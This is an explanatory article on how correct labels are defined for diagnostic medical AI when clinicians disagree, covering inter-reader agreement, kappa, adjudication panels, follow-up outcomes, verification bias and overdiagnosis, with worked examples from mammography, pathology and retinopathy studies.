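# What counts as a correct label in medical AI when clinicians disagree

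## What a reference standard is and how often clinicians disagree

A diagnostic AI system is a program that takes a medical image, such as a CT scan, a mammogram or a digital picture of a tissue slide, and returns a diagnosis or a probability of disease. Developers build these programs from examples that each pair an image with a label, the answer for that case ("embolism" or "no embolism"). The label usually comes from a reader, a clinician who interprets the image. Readers often disagree, and researchers are divided over how to decide which answer the program will learn from and which will count as right in testing. Developers of general AI systems face a similar difficulty when people or automated graders (language models that score another model's output) judge work that has no answer key.

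### How developers train and score a diagnostic program

During training, the program predicts the label for an image, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring its next prediction for that image closer to the label. Developers repeat this over many images, then run the trained program on a test set of cases kept out of training and count how often its answers match the labels. Two such measures used throughout medicine are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a test classifies as positive, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it classifies as negative.

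Suppose a test set holds 1,000 scans, 100 of them labeled "diseased". The program flags 90 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. A more careful panel then reviews the 45 false alarms and decides that 20 of them show disease. Although the program hasn't changed, its measured sensitivity rises to 92% (110 of 120) and its specificity to 97% (855 of 880).

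*Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) defines a reference standard as the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present, and equates it with what AI researchers call "ground truth". In Mermel's account, opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine what qualifies. The standard may be a widely accepted gold standard or, where none exists, a substitute that correlates closely with patient outcomes. A developer who has neither can still compare a program with some other method, but Mermel says the developer should then report the results as agreement rather than as accuracy, sensitivity or specificity.

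Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that a program that scores 94% against its test labels does not necessarily match clinical reality 94% of the time, because the labels record a professional convention that people apply differently. The paper's example is the bone marrow smear, on which doctors count plasma cells to diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The World Health Organization's criteria require at least 10% clonal plasma cells. Experienced haematologists differ over which borderline cells to count, so whether a patient close to 10% meets the threshold may depend on who does the counting. A program trained on one haematologist's labels learns to draw the line where that person does.

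The recent paper *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* shows how researchers put a reference standard together in practice. It tested software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. A senior radiologist had written the original report on each scan, and two more senior radiologists then reviewed the scan independently. If the radiologists disagreed with each other or with the software, all three discussed the case to settle on a label. This is a form of adjudication, in which readers who disagreed review the case again and agree on one label. To keep the reference standard robust, the researchers excluded scans on which discussion produced no confident answer. Both choices affect the result, because the software helped determine which scans the radiologists reconsidered, and the score omits the scans that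 three senior radiologists could not settle, where a hospital might most want help.

### Measuring agreement between readers

Inter-reader variability is disagreement between readers of the same case. Intra-reader variability is disagreement between one reader's first and second readings of a case, and it can also be large. Pathologists who read the same breast biopsies twice, six months apart, agreed with themselves on only 53% of cases with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), according to figures in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*.

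The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two readers give the same answer. That percentage flatters them when one answer is much more common than the other, since two people who said "negative" nearly every time would agree on nearly everything without looking at a single scan. Kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement between readers beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

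kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take 100 scans. Both readers say "positive" on 10 and "negative" on 80, and they split on the remaining 10, five each way.

| | Reader B positive | Reader B negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A positive | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Reader A negative | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 0.90. Each reader called 15% of the scans positive, so if their calls were independent, both would call a scan positive in 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of cases and negative in 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Chance agreement is therefore 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61. On a commonly used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement.

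But kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the mix of cases. If the same two readers had still disagreed on 10 scans in 100 but had agreed on 45 positives and 45 negatives, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

This effect appears in English breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed the decisions of 192 readers on 401,682 women, using only mammograms that the two readers had interpreted independently. Readers agreed 93.6% of the time at a woman's first screen and 97.2% at later screens, when they had earlier mammograms for comparison. Kappa was 0.62 in both groups because readers recall fewer women at later screens, and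 the lower recall rate reduced kappa enough to offset the rise in agreement. Among women at their first screen, kappa was higher for those who turned out to have cancer (0.79) than for the rest (0.59), although readers agreed less often about the women with cancer (89.8% against 93.6%).

Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening and recommend raw percentages or two other corrected measures. For the 100 scans in the table above, those two measures give 0.80 and 0.87, while kappa gives 0.61. But all these alternatives can mislead in the opposite direction, because plainly normal mammograms dominate them. At first screens, at least one reader wanted to recall 10,721 women, and both readers wanted to recall 5,179 (48%) of them. A developer would therefore get a rather different set of "positive" mammograms depending on which reader supplied the labels, even though readers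 in this programme agree on more than nine decisions in ten.

### Pathologists

The best-known evidence on how often pathologists disagree about tissue slides comes from Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*. They recruited 115 practising pathologists in eight US states and gave each 60 breast biopsies, one slide per biopsy, from a pool of 240. The pathologists worked alone and classified each case as benign without atypia, atypia, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) or invasive cancer. To set the reference standard, three internationally recognised breast pathologists read all 240 cases independently, then resolved their differences over four full-day meetings.

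Of the 6,900 diagnoses that the participants gave, 75.3% matched the panel's. The average conceals a wide spread between categories.

| Panel's final diagnosis | Participants matched it | Participants chose something more severe | Participants chose something less severe | Panel members' own first readings matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
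| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

Of the 27 participants who reviewed one of the atypia slides, nine called it benign, 13 called it atypia and five called it DCIS. A woman diagnosed with DCIS may have surgery or radiation, while a woman with a benign result normally has neither.

The right-hand column of the table shows that the three experts also disagreed. Before discussion, they agreed unanimously on 180 of the 240 cases, and for atypia, one in five of their first readings differed from the diagnosis they later agreed on. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that no perfect standard exists and that they have no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. They also tested a different standard, substituting the participants' most common diagnosis in the 17 cases where the panel had initially been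 divided and then settled on a different one. The results barely changed, so the disagreement was among the participants themselves and did not come from an unusual panel.

In *Dubious Diagnoses?*, Schubert and Misialek (2015) criticised the study because participants had one slide per case and could not ask for a second opinion or more tissue, and because the test sets contained far more borderline cases than a pathologist meets in ordinary work. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but makes up 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice, so the overall agreement rate of 75.3% is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary biopsy gets the diagnosis an expert panel would give it. The case mix matters much less for the agreement rate on atypia itself, since using fewer atypia slides would have raised the overall rate without making anyone better at recognising atypia. Participants also had some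 sense of when they might disagree with the panel. They matched its diagnosis on 81% of the cases they rated easier and 62% of those they rated harder.

A newer study of skin lesions avoids part of this criticism because it used consecutive cases from eight German university hospitals. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight expert pathologists, with a median of 34 years' experience, to classify 792 lesions that doctors suspected of being melanoma. The choices were invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, a harmless mole and "other". All eight agreed on 424 lesions, or 53.5%. Kappa for multiple readers was 0.70 overall and 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma. The experts were unanimous on ten of the 73 lesions that ended up with that label. As with the breast biopsies, agreement was weakest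 for cases between the clearly harmless and the clearly malignant.

Haggenmüller and colleagues released the images and labels for AI research. They labelled each lesion by majority vote among eight readers working independently. For 72 lesions, no diagnosis got five of the eight votes, so the most experienced pathologist decided. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and non-invasive melanoma less often. Of the 72 lesions, 37 were labelled invasive melanoma, and they make up 19% of all the invasive melanomas in the dataset. Of those 37 tumours, 34 were no more than a millimetre thick. A program trained on these labels will therefore reproduce one expert's tendencies on the early tumours that most divided the panel.

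Majority vote can also make labels look more certain than they are. In *HER2‐Ultralow*, three pathologists rescored 300 breast cancer slides for faint traces of HER2, a protein doctors test for when choosing treatment. At least two of the three agreed on 97% of the slides, so nearly all had a majority label, but all three agreed on only 43%.

### Radiologists

Many radiology programs have to locate an abnormality as well as report that one exists, so their labels are marks at particular places on the scan. Zhou, Chan and colleagues, in *Variabilities in Reference Standard by Radiologists and Performance Assessment*, measured how much such marks vary. Two experienced chest radiologists independently marked every clot they could find on 40 CT scans of patients with pulmonary embolism. Together they made 545 distinct marks and agreed on 444, or 81.5%. They disagreed on the other 101, which were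 spread across 36 of the 40 scans.

Each radiologist then reread the disputed marks alone, and the two discussed any they still disagreed on. They accepted 65 of the 101 as real clots and rejected the other 36. The first radiologist had missed 48 of the 65, and the second had missed 17. With the undisputed marks included, the final reference standard contained 509 clots. If the researchers had relied on the first radiologist alone, a program that found exactly those 509 would have appeared to raise 48 false alarms and miss 14 clots, because the first radiologist had made 14 of the marks that were later rejected.

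The two radiologists could settle only the marks on which they differed. When the same group presented an early version of this work, they also ran their own detection software on the 40 scans. Ridley's *CAD may boost CT detection of pulmonary embolism* reports that the software found 17 clots that both radiologists had missed, though it also raised more than 22 false alarms per scan. The consensus process never covered those clots because neither radiologist had marked them, and agreement statistics count such shared misses as agreement.

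Radiologists also disagree about whether a patient has an embolism at all. NEJM Journal Watch describes a review of 937 lung CT scans from one year at an Irish university hospital, 174 of which the reporting radiologist had read as positive. Three experienced chest radiologists reviewed those 174 scans, and in 45 of them (26%) all three saw no embolism. Because they reviewed only the positive scans, they could not find clots that the original reports had missed. A developer who took labels from that hospital's reports would have trained a program to find embolism on 45 scans where three specialists saw none.

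### The patient's condition and the content of the image

So far, a "correct" label could describe either what the patient has or what the image can show. The two usually match. For example, a large tumour in the breast also appears as a large white mass on the mammogram. They differ when a woman has a cancer that is invisible on the X-ray, because she should be labelled "cancer" while her mammogram should be labelled "nothing suspicious".

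A correct reading of an image can also differ from the patient's final diagnosis. Onega, Anderson and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing a gold standard for test sets*, wanted test cases for assessing readers of mammograms, and could not simply use the patients' eventual diagnoses. Some cancers that surface between two screening appointments do not show on the earlier mammogram, and some benign findings need further imaging before anyone can know they are benign. A reader who recalls a woman with a suspicious but harmless lump has read the mammogram correctly, but the recall counts as a false alarm if the label is based on her final diagnosis.

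In their study of English screening data, Quinn and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if doctors found it at the screen in question, before the next screen, or at the next screen, normally three years later. Of the women at a first screen, 1,279 had cancer, and for 461 of them (36%) neither reader had asked for a recall. Some of those tumours were probably invisible at the time and some may not have existed yet, while others may have been visible and overlooked; the counts alone don't show how many were in each group. Both readers were therefore wrong 461 times if the standard is the women's later diagnoses, but some smaller, unknown number of times if the standard is what the mammograms could have shown. A developer who tests a program on such images faces the same ambiguity when counting its errors.

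In pathology the two questions are harder to separate, because the pathologist's reading of a biopsy normally serves as the final diagnosis. Elmore and colleagues note that the features of breast tissue form a continuum from benign to malignant, which the diagnostic categories divide. For a slide near the boundary between atypia and DCIS, there may be no further test, and the only outside check is what happens to the woman in later years.

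### Five answers

Researchers have given five main answers to what makes a label correct. The first takes the label from later evidence about the patient, such as a biopsy after a scan or a cancer diagnosis in the years that follow. The second uses the label that experts reach by adjudication, in which they see where they differ and discuss the case. The third, from statisticians, is the latent class model, which treats the true disease status as unobserved and estimates it, together with each reader's error rates, from the pattern of readings. This model usually assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true status is fixed, one reader's errors don't help predict another's. The fourth treats the spread of expert opinion as the correct answer, to be recorded as a soft label that gives each possible answer a probability. The slide that divided 27 pathologists would be labeled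 33% benign, 48% atypia and 19% DCIS. The fifth uses no label and only checks whether the program's answers are as close to the experts' answers as the experts' answers are to one another.

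## The view that later evidence about the patient gives the correct label

On this view, the correct label for a scan is what doctors later establish about the patient by a better method than rereading the scan. The main argument for such labels is that they do not repeat the readers' mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 women have mammograms and ten have breast cancer. A radiologist recalls seven of the ten. A program flags the same seven and two of the three that the radiologist missed. If the radiologist's readings serve as the labels, the radiologist has a perfect score and the program's two extra flags count as false alarms. If the labels come from what later happened to the women, the program found nine cancers and the radiologist found seven. A developer who takes labels from a group of readers can show that a program matches those readers, but not that it outperforms them.

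### Kinds of later evidence and what they cost

A second, more informative kind of imaging is usually the quickest option. LumineticsCore, an AI system for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), works from photographs of two areas of the retina. *What is a reference standard?*, a page by the system's manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, describes a trial in which specialist graders at the University of Wisconsin set the reference standard using wide-field stereo photographs and optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina in three dimensions. The graders could therefore see signs of disease that the program's photographs might not show. Everyone in such a trial needs the extra imaging, and people still have to interpret it.

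A biopsy gives evidence about the tissue itself, but it is invasive, so doctors normally perform one only when something looks suspicious. A pathologist must then read the slide.

Follow-up also covers people who never had a biopsy. Researchers wait, then search medical records or a cancer registry for later diagnoses. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has a cancer found at a screen or in the next two years, so these studies need very large numbers of women as well as time. In November 2026 England launched a trial of AI in breast screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

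For some conditions the patient's symptoms matter more than any test, but hospitals seldom store them with the image. According to slides published by the National Academies, every hospital's imaging system has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with the patient's own account of pain are much harder to find.

Death is the kind of later evidence that is hardest to dispute, but it takes the longest to observe. The UK Age trial recruited 160,921 women aged 39 to 41 between 1990 and 1997 to test whether annual mammograms in their forties would prevent deaths from breast cancer. The BMJ's *Breast cancer* reported that when the final results appeared, some experts objected that treatment had improved greatly since the trial began. A developer who waited that long for labels would also be training a program on images from machines that hospitals had since replaced.

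### How follow-up defines a missed cancer

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening and used follow-up to count the cancers that each kind missed. In one group, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main result, which concerns interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screen, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

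| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women (implied by the first two rows) | about 6.4 | about 5.0 |

The trial showed that screening with AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, which was its aim. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, calls the 12% reduction clinically relevant in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The figures don't support that claim, since the reduction could be due to chance. He also notes that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes.

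The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but it is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78%. Without AI, some of those extra cancers would presumably have been diagnosed more than two years later, in which case the AI helped to find them early. Others might never have been diagnosed, and two years of follow-up cannot distinguish the two groups.

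The length of follow-up also determines what counts as a false alarm. Gotkine and Sohrabi (2026) report in *AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk* that AI scores rise over successive mammograms in women who go on to develop cancer and stay stable in other women. If a program flags a woman four years before her diagnosis, the flag counts as a false alarm in a study with two years of follow-up but as correct in a study with five.

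In ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish trial, researchers ran AI software on mammograms that readers had already called negative, and selected 1,315 women with high risk scores (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*). If the readers' verdicts were the labels, all 1,315 would count as false positives. Some of the women then had an MRI scan. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 of the women without MRI had an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or cancer in the lymph nodes, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 of those with MRI. Most of the women the software selected had none of these outcomes, but it had identified a real risk among women whose mammograms had been called negative.

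Researchers do not always use follow-up for every figure they report. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations that counted both the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers. The AI gave a higher score to an examination with cancer than to one without in 93% of possible pairs. The Norwegian researchers also suggest sending only the high-scoring scans to a radiologist for a second reading, which could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that readers found at screening. The 2.7% does not include cancers that the readers missed.

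### Training on patients' pain

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, based on visible features such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. The grades match patients' pain rather poorly. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse, or their knees have damage that the scale does not capture.

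In 2021 a group of computer scientists, economists and health researchers published a test of these explanations. They trained a program to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray, using 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was still 9.7 points among knees that radiologists had given the same grade, and 6.1 points among knees with the same score from the program. The National Academies slides give these results as percentages, with the grades accounting for 9% of the gap and the program for 43%.

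The radiologists and the program had the same X-rays, so the images contained information about pain that the grades left out. A program trained to reproduce the grades would have learned to leave it out too. Omitting this information could affect treatment. If severe pain and a severe grade together made a knee eligible for replacement, 11% of Black patients' knees would be eligible. Using the program's score instead of the grade would raise that to 22%. The researchers did not observe any decisions about surgery, however, and do not know whether the additional patients would benefit from it.

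The program was also a weak predictor of any one person's pain. It explained 16% of the variation between knees, compared with 10% for the grades. Kelli Allen, a rheumatology professor who was not involved, says in The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* that X-rays will never correspond perfectly to pain, however doctors score them. Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, had similar difficulty predicting pain in 17,157 patients at Emory University. All their models were off by an average of about two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

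Training on outcomes can introduce other errors, because a program may rely on a shortcut, an incidental feature of the image that correlates with the outcome. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identify a potential shortcut of this kind in predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*. The 2021 team checked for some shortcuts and found that their program still predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial and income group, so it was not merely detecting a patient's race or income.

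Most developers still use the radiologists' grades as labels. Of 28 studies in the review *Deciphering knee osteoarthritis diagnostic features with explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), 18 built models to reproduce the Kellgren–Lawrence grade and only four used outcomes that patients reported. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* still calls the scale the gold standard, though it cites reliability between readers as low as 0.56. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) warns that surgeons typically require at least grade 3 before they replace a knee, so a program that mistakes a 3 for a 2 could prevent the patient from being referred. A patient in severe pain whose knee really is a grade 2 also falls below that threshold, and more accurate grading would not help.

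### When only some patients get the harder test

Labels from a more definitive test can still repeat the readers' mistakes if the readers decide who gets that test. This is called verification bias. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 have a disease, and doctors biopsy only the 160 people a reader flags. The biopsies cannot find any cases the reader missed.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
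| Reader says positive; all have a biopsy | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Reader says negative; none has a biopsy | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The reader's true sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 90%, but nobody knows how many of the 840 unbiopsied people have the disease. A researcher who analyses only the biopsied patients will find a sensitivity of 100%, because the reader flagged all 70 known cases, and a specificity of zero, because the reader also flagged all 90 healthy people in that group. If the researcher instead assumes that everyone without a biopsy is healthy, sensitivity is still 100% and specificity is 90.3%. Under that assumption, a new program that finds 20 of the 30 cases the reader missed will appear to have raised 20 false alarms.

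Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that estimates are generally biased when a second test depends on the result of the first and the analysis ignores this. The size of the bias depends on factors including how common the disease is and whether the two tests tend to make the same errors.

One remedy is to give the harder test to a random sample of the people with negative results. If 84 of the 840 had a biopsy, about three would have the disease, and counting each ten times would recover the missing 30. But an estimate based on three people is very uncertain, and few doctors would biopsy healthy-looking tissue just to get a label. An extra scan is easier to justify. Following everyone over time, as in MASAI, avoids the problem without further tests, but it finds only the cancers that grow enough for someone to notice.

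### Whether a biopsy shows what matters

Even if every patient had a biopsy, a pathologist would have to decide what the tissue showed. Adamson and Welch argue in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (2019) that this decision cannot serve as a gold standard. Patients and doctors want to know whether a tumour will cause symptoms or death if they leave it alone, but a pathologist judges how the cells look at one moment. Adamson and Welch, as quoted in Healthcare IT News, predict that machine diagnoses of early cancer will be more consistent than human ones but "won't necessarily be closer to the truth".

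They argue first that pathologists disagree about the same slide, especially when the lesion is small and early, as the breast biopsy study in the previous section also found. Their second point would apply even if pathologists always agreed. Some lesions meet the definition of cancer but would never cause harm, and finding them is called overdiagnosis. According to the New Statesman (2026), doctors generally cannot tell these cancers from the dangerous ones, so they treat both with equal aggression.

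In a Miami Herald opinion article, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, Adamson and Welch apply this to a Google Health program that had outperformed radiologists on mammograms, with biopsy results as the labels. They expect such programs to find subtler abnormalities, which will lead to more biopsies and require pathologists to judge ever smaller irregularities. Each time a pathologist calls a harmless lesion cancer, the patient may have needless surgery, and the program gets credit for a correct detection. Some of the extra cancers found in MASAI could be harmless lesions like these.

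Adamson and Welch propose having a diverse panel of pathologists examine each biopsy and training the program on three categories: all agree that it is cancer, all agree that it is not, and the panel disagrees. Riboldi (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, adds that lesions on which the panel disagrees should get further attention from the pathologist and perhaps more conservative treatment.

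The size of the panel partly determines which cases fall into the middle category, where pathologists disagree. If each pathologist independently has a 5% chance of rejecting a diagnosis of cancer, then for the same tissue a panel of three will be unanimous for cancer 86% of the time and a panel of eight 66% of the time. Agreement among pathologists also doesn't establish whether a cancer is dangerous. They may all recognise a cancer that would never have grown, or disagree about one that will kill the patient. Adamson and Welch say that patients with a disputed early cancer should be more optimistic about their prognosis. That is plausible, but only follow-up can establish it.

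Other researchers dispute how common overdiagnosis is. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports a study of more than 57,000 women in the British screening programme, which estimated that 3.7% of cancers found at screening were overdiagnosed. At that rate, nearly all the "cancer" labels from screening would refer to disease that matters. But published estimates range from 0% to over 50% (*Estimations of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*). Researchers estimate the rate by comparing cancers in screened and unscreened women. Screening brings diagnoses forward, so the screened group has more cancers at first, and the estimate depends on how long researchers wait, or assume they must wait, for the unscreened group to catch up. The comparison also doesn't identify which women were overdiagnosed, so a developer cannot use it to correct individual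 labels.

A better reply is that the objection matters less for some programs than others. A pathologist looking at cells will not usually repeat a radiologist's mistake about a shadow on a mammogram. Biopsy results can therefore show that a mammography program finds more of the cases pathologists call cancer than radiologists find, even if pathologists define cancer too broadly. A program that reads biopsy slides gets no such independent check, because the pathologist's opinion is what it has to improve on.

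### How treatment changes the outcome

Waiting to see which patients fall ill cannot always settle the correct labels for a program that reads slides, because doctors treat patients in the meantime. If a surgeon removes an early lesion and the woman stays well, her later health cannot show which label was right, since either the operation prevented an invasive cancer or she would never have developed one.

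Treatment can reverse the link a program learns between a sign and a patient's risk. Suppose 100 patients have a dangerous sign on their scans, and 40 of them would die without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and 10 die. Another 100 patients lack the sign and get no treatment, and 15 of them die. A program trained on these deaths would learn to associate the dangerous sign with a lower risk of death.

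One reason Digital Diagnostics gives for not testing its retinopathy system against patients' eventual loss of sight is that researchers would have to leave the disease untreated. The trial's graders instead used a severity scale from earlier research that had followed how the disease progresses. This is a reasonable compromise, but the labels are again expert readings, with older outcome data to justify the scale.

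Prostate cancer poses a similar problem. Researchers can test whether a program's grades or pathologists' grades better predict relapse. *The importance of study design in the application of artificial intelligence methods* (2019), a letter about a study of one such program, calls this comparison an obvious idea but disputes the study's claim to have improved grading. The tissue came from prostates that surgeons had removed, so relapses in those patients can show which grades better predict the course of the disease after surgery, but not which tumours needed surgery.

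Randomised trials avoid part of this difficulty because they compare groups, so nobody needs to know what would have happened to a particular patient. Hall reports that the extra scans in ScreenTrustMRI prevented about 19 interval cancers per 1,000 women, which the researchers could establish without knowing which women had benefited. A hospital needs this kind of result to decide whether to adopt a program, but training one requires a correct label for each image, which a trial does not provide for patients who have been treated.

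## The view that experts agreeing after discussion give the correct label

When no later test can establish what a patient had, many researchers ask several experts to discuss the case and take the answer they agree on as the correct label. The main argument for this is that experts often disagree only because one of them overlooked something. If a colleague points to a tiny spot on a photograph, a reader who missed it will usually accept that it is there. If three readers vote without discussing the case, two who missed the spot will outvote the one who saw it.

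### How a panel settles on a label

Adjudication normally starts with each expert reading every case alone and recording an answer, so that colleagues don't influence each other's first impressions. The panel then reviews the cases on which the answers differ. The members may meet in person, or they may use a web tool where each in turn looks at the image again, reads the others' comments and enters a new answer. They stop when they all agree or reach a limit, such as two rounds.

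Researchers also need a rule for cases that discussion doesn't settle. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, three radiologists discussed the dental X-rays they had read differently, and took a majority vote if they still disagreed.

A senior clinician can instead settle disagreements without discussion. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a project in India where a senior retinal consultant ruled on photographs that two graders had read differently. This takes less of the experts' time, but every disputed label then depends on one person's habits, as happened with 72 lesions in the German melanoma study.

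Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues reviewed 318 studies from 2012 to 2022 in which experts supplied the reference standard (*Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*). In 31% of them, the test being evaluated was software, such as an AI program.

| Type of panel | What happens when experts disagree | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | A rule such as majority vote decides, or the researchers drop the case | 33% |
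| Consensus | The panel discusses every case together from the start | 27% |
| Staged | Experts read alone, then discuss the cases on which they differ | 11% |
| Tiebreaker | Another expert decides | 8% |
| Unclear or not reported | – | 21% |

The full procedure, with independent readings first and discussion afterwards, is the "staged" type, which only about one study in nine used.

### Grading diabetic retinopathy

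Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared grades reached by discussion with grades reached by vote. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. An early sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is easy to miss or mistake for dust on the lens. Three retina specialists each graded the same 1,813 photographs alone, then reviewed every photograph they disagreed on until all three agreed. Three ophthalmologists outside this panel graded the same photographs without discussing them.

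The table shows how well each group's undiscussed grades identified the photographs that the panel finally graded moderate or worse.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, one at a time | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Retina specialists, majority vote | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Ophthalmologists, one at a time | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Ophthalmologists, majority vote | 83.8% | 98.1% |

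The three specialists also set the reference standard, so their own figures need careful reading. One specialist's sensitivity of 74.4% means that their first readings identified about three-quarters of the cases they later accepted as moderate or worse.

The specialists' majority vote missed 25 of the 210 photographs in that group. In 22 of the 25, at least two of the three specialists had at first seen no retinopathy. Over the whole set, discussion changed 113 of the majority's grades, raising 97 and lowering 16. Either the specialists had overlooked many real lesions, or discussion made them more willing to call a mark a lesion. A second kind of eye scan might have shown which explanation was right, but the panel had only the photographs.

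The panel disagreed with the ophthalmologists' majority vote on 193 photographs. A retina specialist reviewed them and recorded the likely cause of each disagreement.

| Likely cause | Photographs | Panel's grade was higher | Panel's grade was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Whether a mark was an artefact, such as dust | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| Whether a mark was a haemorrhage or a microaneurysm | 30 | 16 | 14 |
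| How far the lesions extended | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Whether a haemorrhage was present | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Discussion works well for the first two causes, which account for 56% of the disagreements. One person can point out a missed microaneurysm, and another can notice that a "lesion" is dust on the lens because it appears in the same place on photographs of different patients. Deciding between a haemorrhage and a microaneurysm is different, because everyone can see the mark but they disagree about what to call it. If the photograph shows nothing else, that choice determines whether the disease is graded mild or moderate. One specialist judged these causes, and calling a microaneurysm "missed" assumes that the panel was right about it.

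Adjudication takes too long to use on a large training set, so Krause and colleagues trained their program on about 1.67 million photographs with ordinary grades. Retina specialists adjudicated a separate 3,737 photographs, which the developers used to tune the program. They tried different settings, such as image resolution and network design, and kept those that did best on the adjudicated photographs.

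They measured the results by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with disease than to one without. A program that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For moderate or worse retinopathy, the AUC rose from 0.942 for an earlier program to 0.986 for the new one. The journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), gives the earlier program's AUC as 0.934. In both versions the researchers say that a small set of adjudicated grades allowed substantial improvements. But the new program also had sharper images, more training photographs and a newer network design, and sharper images alone had raised the AUC to 0.960. Krause and colleagues did not report results for the same program tuned on ordinary grades, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adjudication.

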